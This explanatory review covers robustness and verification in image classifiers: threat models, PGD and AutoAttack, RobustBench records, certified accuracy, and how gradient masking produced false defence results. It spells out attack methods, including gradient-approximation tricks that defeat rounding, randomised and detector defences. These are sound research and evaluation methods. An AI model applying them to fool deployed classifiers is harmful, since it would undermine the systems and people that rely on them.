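# Measuring progress on robustness and verification in near-term AI safety

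## What is being measured?

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs are unusual or someone has tampered with them. Verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a system has such a property. Both belong to AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it. Researchers can put numbers on both, which is an advantage over many other questions in the field, but different kinds of numbers are easy to confuse.

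A safety problem is near-term when systems that exist today already show the failure. For example, image classifiers (programs that sort pictures into categories) can mislabel slightly altered photographs, so one group can propose a remedy now and another can immediately try to break it. Near-term problems can still be hard to solve. Researchers described this failure in 2013, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on a yearly contest between proof tools, still describes neural network verification as an open problem (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

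### Where the list of problems comes from

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, sorted research into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term priorities include verification (did the builders build the system right?), validity (did they build the right system?), security against tampering, and human control over a system already running.

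In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) chose five kinds of accident because they were "ready for experimentation today". One of the five is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it encounters in use. In their example, a cleaning robot learns habits in an office that may be dangerous on a factory floor.

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) named four problems as ready for research. One is robustness, which they use to cover both rare events and deliberate attacks. They also argued for starting early, because other people need years to look for flaws in safety methods. Their example is Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which passed peer review and stood for years before anyone found the mistake.

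These lists raise two questions that today's systems can help answer: whether an attacker can make a model fail, and whether anyone can prove that it will not.

### Attacks and their limits

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change too small to see could switch a network's answer, and that the same altered image often fooled other networks with different designs or training data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows two pictures of a panda that look identical to a person, but the network labels only one of them "panda". In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, by moving each value in the image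 by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store.

Any claim of robustness depends on a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, what they may know and what resources they may use. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues insist on one in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), because without it a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, since an attacker who may repaint the whole picture always wins. They also follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography: the defender should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and should keep secret only something easy to replace, like a key. An attack that exceeds the stated limits does not refute the defender's claim, but it can still be worth publishing, since it may show that the defence has little practical use.

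The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows. A standard figure for small colour photographs is 8/255. Each pixel is stored as three numbers, for red, green and blue, which range from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness). A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each number by up to 8, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Under the rules of the *cifar10 challenge*, a public invitation to attack a classifier of such photographs, the attacker may change all the values independently. Researchers call this an ℓ∞ budget because it limits the size of the largest single change but not the number of changes.

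The budget doesn't measure whether a person would notice the change. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an attack at this budget on models that take in both images and text. The altered images averaged 0.067 on LPIPS, a scale of visible difference where higher means more different. Re-saving an image as a nearly lossless JPEG scored 0.006, and trimming it by two pixels and resizing it scored 0.074. So the attack changes an image about as much as a minor edit does, and a careful viewer can see the change in a minority of the images.

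### Average case and worst case

Ordinary testing measures the average case. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and a few thousand samples are enough to estimate it well. Robustness to an attacker is a worst-case quantity. For a classifier f and a budget ε, an image x with correct label y counts as robust only if

f(x′) = y for every x′ in which no value differs from x by more than ε.

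The true robust accuracy is the share of test images that meet this condition. Nobody can measure it by trying every altered version of each image, because there are too many. An image in CIFAR-10, the collection used in the challenge above, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. At 8/255, each number can take up to 17 whole levels, so a single image has up to 17^3072 altered versions, a figure with nearly 3,800 digits.

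Testing a system on random inputs is not much help in finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so they would probably not distinguish this system from one that never fails. An attacker searching for a failure may find one quickly.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why the search is so much stronger than chance. A linear model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, that is about 96 times m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if the weights are all equally large, they typically shift the total by only about 1.7 times m. Real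 networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

Their experiments support this. One kind of network misread 0.94% of unaltered handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, in the direction that most increased the network's error, it misread 89.4%. Training on digits with random noise added hardly helped. The error rate on the shifted digits was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

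Worst-case testing is useful even where nobody expects an attacker. Carlini and colleagues reason that if a determined adversary cannot make the system fail, chance is unlikely to either. However, that argument applies only to inputs the threat model covers. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a self-driving car will meet stop signs printed on shirts and stop signs that a traffic officer is holding upside down. A threat model with a budget of 8 brightness levels covers neither case.

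### A ceiling and a floor

Since the true robust accuracy is usually out of reach, researchers close in on it from two sides.

Researchers use attacks to bound a model's robustness from above. A successful attack shows that the model is not robust on that image, because anyone can feed it the altered image and see the wrong label. If an attack fails, there may be no change that would fool the model, or the attack may have been too weak to find one. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attack used, is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robustness. This holds for both a single attack and a standard battery such as AutoAttack.

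Researchers use proofs to set a lower limit on a model's robustness. A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a neural network, and the exact statement of that property is called the specification. In the contest that Ladner and colleagues describe, a specification has a condition on the input (say, every value is within ε of a given image) and a condition on the output (the correct label still gets the highest score). Given the specification, the network and a time limit, the verifier may prove the property, find a counterexample, run out of time or stop without an answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier has proved that the model is correct under every allowed change. It is a lower limit because the model may also be robust on inputs without a proof.

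The lower limit depends on the verifier being sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches an answer. Neither property is much use alone. A program that always replied "unknown" would be sound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) note in *No Soundness in the Real World* that an ordinary attack becomes a complete method if it answers "robust" whenever it finds nothing. This method passes every robust image, but it also passes every image whose weakness it fails to find, so treating a failed attack as a proof amounts to using an unsound verifier.

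Suppose a model correctly classifies 90 of 100 test images. An attack then makes it misclassify 20 of those 90, and a verifier proves it robust on 55 of the remaining 70.

| Images | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Wrong before any attack | Not robust |
| 20 | Right at first, wrong after the attack | Not robust |
| 55 | Right, with a proof for every allowed change | Robust |
| 15 | Right, the attack failed, no proof | Undecided |

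Clean accuracy is 90%, robust accuracy measured under attack is 70%, and certified accuracy is 55%. The true robust accuracy lies between 55% and 70%, depending on the 15 undecided images. For the same model, a stronger attack can only lower the 70%, and a better verifier can only raise the 55%. So a rise in published robust accuracy may come from a better model or a weaker attack, and a rise in certified accuracy may come from the verifier alone.

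Comparing the two limits is also a way to check the proofs. If accuracy under attack were lower than certified accuracy, an attack would have succeeded on an image that was supposedly proven robust, so something would be wrong with the proof. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) finds that accuracy under attack is higher than certified accuracy at every budget it tests.

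The gap between the upper limit (robust accuracy) and the lower limit (certified accuracy) varies widely. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared training methods on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 2/255. The best of the methods that train a network to be easy to verify gave a clean accuracy of 78.82%, a robust accuracy of 67.69% and a certified accuracy of 64.41%, a gap of about three points between the limits. A network trained on attacked images scored higher on the measures that need no proof, with 88.67% clean and 72.41% robust accuracy. But the verifier failed on all of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each, so the network's certified accuracy was roughly zero. We can't tell from the limits alone which network is more robust. The second network's true figure is probably well above zero, since networks trained this way have held up against strong attacks,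 but nobody has proved it.

The upper and lower limits on robust accuracy sometimes meet. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) ran a complete verifier on an MNIST classifier at a budget of 0.1, a tenth of the brightness range. Earlier methods had placed the classifier's robust accuracy between 94.18% and 95.89%. The verifier found a proof or a counterexample for every test image, giving an exact figure of 95.62%. The attack's estimate was close in that case, but on a network of the same design at a budget of 0.4, its estimate was 60.78% and the exact figure was 51.02%. Complete verification can also be slow. On another network with the same layout but different training, the verifier ran out of time after 20 minutes on some images, which left a gap of three percentage points between the upper and lower limits.

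A certified figure covers only the images in the test set, as Carlini and colleagues stress, and proves nothing about new ones. It also applies to the network as a mathematical object, and Szász and colleagues show that rounding and the order of operations on real hardware can make the running network behave differently. *SoundnessBench* (2024) adds that a soundly designed verifier can still have bugs in its code.

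The specification may also describe the wrong goal. Russell and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to collect as much dirt as possible. It can do this by dumping its dirt and collecting it again, and a proof that it meets the specification would not reveal the problem.

### Solved, partly solved, reframed

Claims that a problem is "solved" need as much care as the scores. A problem is solved when a result meets a criterion that researchers in the field had already agreed on. Tjeng and colleagues solved a very small problem in this sense when they computed the exact robustness of certain digit classifiers on a fixed set of images.

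A problem is partly solved when a result meets the criterion only under narrower conditions than the problem specifies. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) describes a defence that did well against small changes spread over all the pixels but was highly vulnerable to large changes in a few of them. It concluded that even MNIST's simple digits were "far from being solved". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes a similar distinction for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. It accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, but denies that this establishes any general guarantee.

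Researchers reframe a problem when they replace the question they are trying to answer. Hendrycks and colleagues urged this for adversarial examples in 2021. They observed that malware writers have no reason to make a program nearly identical to a harmless one, as long as it gets past the detector. The better question is therefore whether an attacker can get past the detector by any practical means, not whether the detector withstands every small change. Such a reframing may well be progress, but it does not answer the original question.

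## How is robustness to small image changes scored?

To test whether a classifier withstands every small change to an image, which was the original question, researchers mostly run AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on the CIFAR-10 test photographs. They use a budget of 8/255 and report the model's robust accuracy. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks the results. The best score has risen from 44% to 75%, and the models that raised it were all trained on attacked images.

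### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attack and the defence into a single formula:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_δ∈S L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the formula, x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change, S is the set of changes within the budget, and θ is the network's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. The attacker looks for the δ in S that makes the loss as large as possible. E averages that worst loss over images and labels from the data source D, and the trainer looks for the weights that make the average as small as possible. Training a network this way, on attacked images, is called adversarial training. If the worst loss for an image is close to zero, no allowed change can fool the network on that image.

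Finding the exact maximum is out of reach for large networks, so attackers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). They start from a random point within the budget and repeat this step:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sgn(∇_x L(θ, x_t, y)) )

The gradient ∇_x L gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each input value. The function sgn keeps only the direction, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. For example, an input value of 120 with a budget of 8 can rise to at most 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and raising it keeps increasing the loss, steps of 2 take it to 127 and then 129. The projection moves it back to 128, where it stays.

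Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images attacked with seven such steps. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under a single full-size step, the attack Goodfellow and colleagues used on digits. This fell to 50.0% under seven smaller steps and 45.8% under 20. They also tried training on single-step attacks, which takes less compute. At this perturbation budget, the network learned to handle those particular changes but had no resistance to PGD.

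Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the worst case by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not rule out a rare and far more damaging change that the search had missed. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own published network, whose robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 44.04%, not far below the 45.8% they reported.

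The main drawback is the extra computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### Four attacks, one score

With PGD, the tester must choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a poor choice makes a model look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and fixes every setting in advance.

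**Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, starting at 2ε. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. It maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of this loss can round to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. A defender can cause this by multiplying all the network's output scores by a large constant, which changes none of its answers.

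**Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio.** Croce and Hein designed a second loss to remove that weakness:

DLR = −(z_y − z_r) / (z_1 − z_3)

Here z_y is the network's score for the correct label, z_r is the highest score among the wrong labels, and z_1 and z_3 are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same constant leaves the ratio unchanged. The loss becomes positive only when a wrong label scores higher than the correct one. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant, which pushes the image towards one wrong label at a time and tries nine of them. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so nine covers every wrong label.

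**FAB** also uses gradients, but it searches for the smallest change that switches the label. It succeeds if that change is within the budget.

**Square Attack** uses no gradients, so it can work on networks whose gradients are misleading. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps the ones that help, based only on the network's output scores.

The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the earlier ones. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail. Croce and Hein's results for three CIFAR-10 networks show why the combination matters. The three are the network from Mądry and colleagues, a 2020 network from Pang and colleagues, and a 2020 defence called k-Winners-Take-All.

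| Robust accuracy under | Mądry and colleagues | Pang and colleagues | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 89.48% | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 44.28% | 0.00% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 0.00% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 35.82% | 20.44% |
| All four combined | 44.04% | 0.00% | 18.50% |

The four attacks give similar results on the Mądry network. Of the 10,000 test images, the network still classifies 4,428 correctly under the strongest single attack and 4,404 under all four, so the other three attacks fool it on only 24 more. On the other two networks, testing with the wrong single attack would have given an accuracy under attack of 89% instead of zero on one, and 79% instead of 18.5% on the other.

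Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Even so, it measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of the 49 non-random models they tested. It is still the usual test, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable evaluation.

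### What RobustBench excludes and corrects

A fixed set of attacks measures some defences much more accurately than others. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore excludes three kinds of defence that tend to make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust.

They exclude networks whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, such as those that round their inputs to a few levels, because gradient attacks get no direction from them. They exclude networks with a random component because these may give different outputs for the same image, so robust accuracy no longer has its usual meaning. The randomness also makes the gradient noisy. They also exclude networks that solve an optimisation problem for each image before giving an output, because an attacker would have to trace the gradient back through the whole procedure, which takes a lot of computation.

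Exclusion doesn't mean a defence is bad. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can improve robustness, admit that their rules may bias the leaderboard, and say they would relax the rules if reliable standard tests appeared. For now, excluded defences are hard to compare with the rest. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes a defence with a random starting state and tests it with a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random draws. It cites RobustBench scores only as context, because RobustBench uses a different test.

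To enter the leaderboard, a team must have a public paper and share its trained network so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. The budget for every entry is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

Outsiders can then correct an entry by submitting results from any stronger attack, including an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. If the new attack lowers a model's robust accuracy, the leaderboard lists the lower figure as the best known one. The correction is often tiny. For the top model of March 2021, an extra attack lowered the figure from 66.58% to 66.56%.

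The gap between reported and measured robust accuracy was much larger for k-Winners-Take-All. Its designers had reported 52.4%, and AutoAttack gave 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, had lowered the figure by more than ten points after the gradient attacks had finished. This was suspicious because an attacker who can see the gradients has more information and should normally do better. When they ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points. Defences with problems like this one account for many of the field's false gains.

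### The record on CIFAR-10

Without adversarial training, a network scores zero on this test. In late 2020, RobustBench's leaderboard website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, listed an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. The record for robust accuracy has changed as follows.

| Year | Best robust accuracy at 8/255 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
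| 2017 | 44.04% | Adversarial training with PGD |
| 2020 | 65.87% | A much larger network and extra training images |
| 2021 | 66.56% | Better use of extra images |
| 2023 | 70.69%, then 71.07% | Better synthetic images, then a modified network design |
| 2024 | 73.71% | Still more synthetic images and computing |
| 2024 | 75.28% | A change to the network after training |

Nearly 22 of the 31 points came by the end of 2020. Much of the later gain came from scale. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their 73.71% model on 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and used more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. They estimate that with further scaling, accuracy would level off near 90%, about where human accuracy on the attacked images does.

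The current record came from a method that needed much less computation, because it altered an existing model without retraining it. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) took the 73.71% model and computed the mean and standard deviation of each group of its internal values over the training images. The altered network replaces any value close to its group's mean with the mean itself. They reasoned that small movements around the mean carry little information about the image but give an attacker something to exploit. The change barely affected clean accuracy.

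The extra 1.57 points warrant caution because, as Amini and colleagues explain, no gradient passes through a value that the network has replaced. The change therefore also removes some of the gradient information that three of AutoAttack's four attacks use. The network as a whole still has usable gradients, and the fourth attack, Square Attack, doesn't need them. A more demanding test would use an attack that substitutes a smooth slope for the flat stretch when it computes the gradient.

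The record still stood in July 2026. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at this budget, dating from 2018 to 2024, and the top score was 75.28%. The leaderboard had no models from 2025 or 2026, so the record may have lasted as much because interest in the contest faded as because the problem is hard.

Researchers still use the test for other purposes. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) is about making single-step adversarial training reliable. This kind of training can suddenly fail partway, leaving a network with no resistance to stronger attacks. The paper's method avoided this failure in all four runs and scored 50.45% on a small network. That is far below the record, but higher than the other fast methods in the comparison. The only method that scored better needed several times as much compute.

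### A forecasting contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group ran a contest in which paid forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks. The earliest date they forecast was June 2022.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solving mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Specialist knowledge, by multiple choice | 57.1% | 67.5% |
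| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | Robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robustness was the only benchmark where progress fell short of the forecast. The actual figure matches the leaderboard's top entry from March 2021, so the record had not improved in 15 months. Over roughly the same period, the best score on MATH rose from 6.9% to 50.3%. Steinhardt found the contrast somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly.

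One year and four benchmarks are weak evidence for a general pattern. The robustness shortfall was under four points and within the range forecasters considered plausible, whereas the MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The prizes were also small, about $20 per person per question. Robust accuracy passed 70.4% in 2023, a year later than forecast.

### The price in clean accuracy

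A model that resists attacks usually makes more mistakes on ordinary images. Bunzel argues that papers on robustness hide this cost, because they compare robust models with one another and seldom with an ordinary model. VanillaBench measures it directly:

Δ_clean = clean accuracy of the robust model − clean accuracy of an ordinary model

The result depends on the choice of ordinary model, so Bunzel uses several. The best ordinary model shows what a user could have had instead. One with the same architecture (internal design) gives a better idea of how much adversarial training itself reduces performance.

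| | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust models compared | 98 | 30 |
| Mean clean accuracy | 87.49% | 73.12% |
| Mean gap to the best ordinary model | −12.01 points | −17.88 points |
| Mean gap to the same architecture | −7.59 points | −8.52 points |
| Most robust model: clean accuracy | 93.6% | 78.80% |
| Most robust model: robust accuracy | 75.28% | 62.12% |
| Most robust model: gap to the best ordinary model | −5.90 points | −12.20 points |

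By these figures, more than a third of the average CIFAR-10 gap comes from differences in architecture rather than adversarial training. Bunzel had to use a closely related design instead of an exact match for over half of the CIFAR-10 models, but this makes little difference, since the gap is 7.92 points with exact matches only. On ImageNet every match is exact.

Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy on unaltered images depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an ordinary model gets 99.5% of unaltered images right and no attacked ones, while the record model gets 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of attacked ones right. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the record model is better only when attackers have altered more than about 7% of the images. That threshold would be lower where mistakes under attack do more harm, as they might in a security system.

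### Objections to one score at one budget

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are too easy to detect. They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and built a simple detector that looks for unusual fine-grained patterns in the network's internal values. AutoAttack fooled the network every time, but only 0.33% of its attacks also escaped the detector. For two older attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, the figures were 47% and about 41%, so the detector did little better than chance against them.

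They also doubt that results on CIFAR-10's tiny images carry over to larger ones. Using a detector that uses only the images, they found that 11% of AutoAttack's changes went undetected on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, compared with 4.33% at 64 × 64. For DeepFool, the rate stayed near one half at both sizes.

The experiment doesn't show that a detector would stop a determined attacker. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a test should assume that the attacker knows about the detector, but the attacks in this test weren't designed to evade it. The comparison between attacks is also uneven. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for the smallest change that works, which is very small on an undefended network, while most of the attacks in AutoAttack can use the full budget without penalty. Against a robust network, every attack would probably need larger and more visible changes.

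The worry about image size is harder to dismiss, because most RobustBench entries are for CIFAR-10. RobustBench also ranks ImageNet models, and MeanSparse raised the record there too, from 59.56% to 62.12%, but the perturbation budget is half as large as for CIFAR-10.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to small changes is necessary but not sufficient, and they warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. But they found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to classify more images correctly under distribution shift, for example when the photographs were blurred or came from another source. Robustness may not be the cause, since the more robust models often had higher clean accuracy as well.

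AutoAttack is also too strong for some purposes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares many kinds of image classifier and finds that AutoAttack pushes nearly all those without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, which makes them hard to tell apart. The comparison therefore uses weaker attacks, which can separate these models but give a looser upper limit on their true robustness.

Another objection is that the choice of 8/255 is arbitrary. Robust accuracy falls as the budget grows, and it may fall faster for one model than for another, so a score at a single budget doesn't show how robust a model is at other budgets. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one training method scores 46.95% under AutoAttack at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

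*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measures the whole curve of robust accuracy against the budget ε, the largest change allowed. For each test image, it uses several attacks to find the smallest change that fools the model. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images whose smallest known change is larger than ε, so one set of attacks covers every budget. The paper ranks models by their Defense Optimality Index, which is the area under a model's curve divided by the area under an ideal defence's curve. The ideal defence does as well on each image as the best real model did on that image. A score of 100% would mean that no other model in the group did better on any image.

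In tests of 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, rankings depended on the attack budget. Across ten AutoAttack budgets, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the ranking. Under an ℓ2 budget, which limits the overall size of the change but lets the attacker concentrate it in a few pixels, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places.

For the standard CIFAR-10 ranking, though, their tables are fairly reassuring. The same seven models take the top seven places on both the index under ℓ∞ budgets and the score at 8/255. The order differs slightly, as the model with the highest index comes third at 8/255, with 66.5% against 67.8% for the two ahead of it. Changing the type of budget matters much more. The model that leads under ℓ∞ drops to 16th out of 20 under ℓ2. A high place on the usual leaderboard is therefore a reasonable guide to robustness at nearby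 budgets of the same type, but a poor one for other types of change.

Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their new method can't fairly test defences that hide gradients, because all its attacks follow them. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for such cases. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, the new method's largest set of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 held-out models, and was 0.2 points weaker on average. The index also depends on which models are in the group. A new model that withstands larger changes on some images raises the ideal curve, which lowers every other model's index even though none has become less robust.

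## Why were so many reported gains false?

Many published defences scored well because the attacks used to test them failed for technical reasons. The most common cause is gradient masking, in which the defence hides the gradient that most attacks follow without making the network harder to fool. A better attack then lowers the score, sometimes to zero.

### How a defence can hide its weak points

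In a simplified example, an image has one pixel, of brightness 120. A network takes the brightness x, computes x − 124, and answers "dog" if the result is positive and "cat" otherwise. The network correctly answers "cat", since 120 − 124 = −4. With a budget of 8, the attacker can change the brightness to any value from 112 to 128. Four of those values, 125 to 128, produce the wrong answer.

PGD finds one of them easily. The result rises by 1 for each unit of brightness, so the gradient points upwards. Steps of 2 take the pixel to 122, 124 and then 126, where the network outputs "dog".

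Now suppose the defender rounds the brightness to the nearest ten before passing it to the network. Every value from 115 to 124 becomes 120. A small change in x therefore changes nothing, and the gradient is exactly zero. The PGD step becomes

x_(t+1) = Π( 120 + 2 · sgn(0) ) = 120

and the attack stays at 120 however long it runs. The tester records the image as robust. But a brightness of 125 rounds up to 130, and 130 − 124 = 6, so the network answers "dog". The same four values fool the network with or without the rounding. Measured robust accuracy on this image has gone from 0% to 100%, and true robust accuracy is still 0%.

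Starting from a random point would help here, because 4 of the 17 allowed values are adversarial. It would help much less on a real image, where thousands of values have to move in the right directions together.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past it. They run the defence with the rounding to get the network's answer, but calculate the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. The gradient is then 1 again, and the pixel moves to 122, 124 and then 126, which rounds to 130. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced this method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and used it on a published set of defences that included rounding pixels to fewer levels and compressing the image as a JPEG. The strongest defence in the set fell to 0% accuracy under attack at the smallest budget its designers had considered.

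Randomness can hide a gradient too. One defence resized and padded each image at random, and its designers dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. Other defences pass the image through a very long chain of calculations, which makes the gradient either extremely small or extremely large.

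### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence can also look strong because its designers tested it only against attackers who didn't know it was there. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors, which try to recognise altered images and reject them. They considered three attackers: one who is unaware of the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how its designers trained it but has to practise on a copy.

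Two of the detectors were trained on attacked images, and on handwritten digits they caught about 98% of the unaware attacker's images. The fully informed attacker beat both every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network. Even the attacker with a copy succeeded 98% of the time.

A third detector relied on a quirk of the test data. It broke each image down into standard patterns and checked whether the rarer ones were unusually strong, as they were in attacked digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border pixels of MNIST images, which are almost always completely black but which the attacks had brightened slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs.

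Against the fully informed attacker, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as digits.

An attack designed with knowledge of a defence can still fail if it optimises for the wrong goal. One detector switched off random parts of the network and measured how much the answer varied. It still caught 60% of the altered images from the first attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for it. They evaded it only after changing the attack's loss function. A designer who had stopped after the first attempt could have honestly reported that the detector withstood an adaptive attack.

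Almost no defence papers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, chosen to cover a variety of ideas. They substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen, using only known tools and attacks simpler than the designers' own. Many designers had reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to theirs. Others had chosen a loss function so poorly matched to the attack's goal that the attack would have failed even with perfect optimisation.

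One of the thirteen was k-Winners-Take-All, which later did badly under AutoAttack too. This defence keeps the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the image can make the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image. The designers had reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version with adversarial training, and their attack cut this to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have done far better, so the defence had made the network less robust.

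Another defence included the step log(exp(y)), which in exact arithmetic returns y unchanged. On a real computer it made the gradient unstable, and removing that step made the defence fail. A third was so random that it misclassified the same unaltered digit on 5% to 10% of tries, so an attacker could resubmit a picture until the network got it wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the evidence for these defences was worthless, but they don't reject the ideas behind them. They contacted the designers of all thirteen defences. One group did not reply, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked.

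Whether an attacker knows about the defence matters just as much today. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tests ways of cleaning up the images that AI agents use to read web-shop pages. It reports that with JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the defence and 8.3% against one who did. With added random noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The samples are small, but the drops are well outside the margins of error. The paper includes both the flattering figures and the weaker ones, as recommended in the earlier re-tests.

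### How common were false gains?

Researchers may choose to attack defences they expect to break, so a list of broken defences can't show how common the problem was. Athalye and colleagues largely avoided this bias by examining all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, that were claimed without proof to be robust to a fully informed attacker. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the team defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two, adversarial training and a close relative of it, held up.

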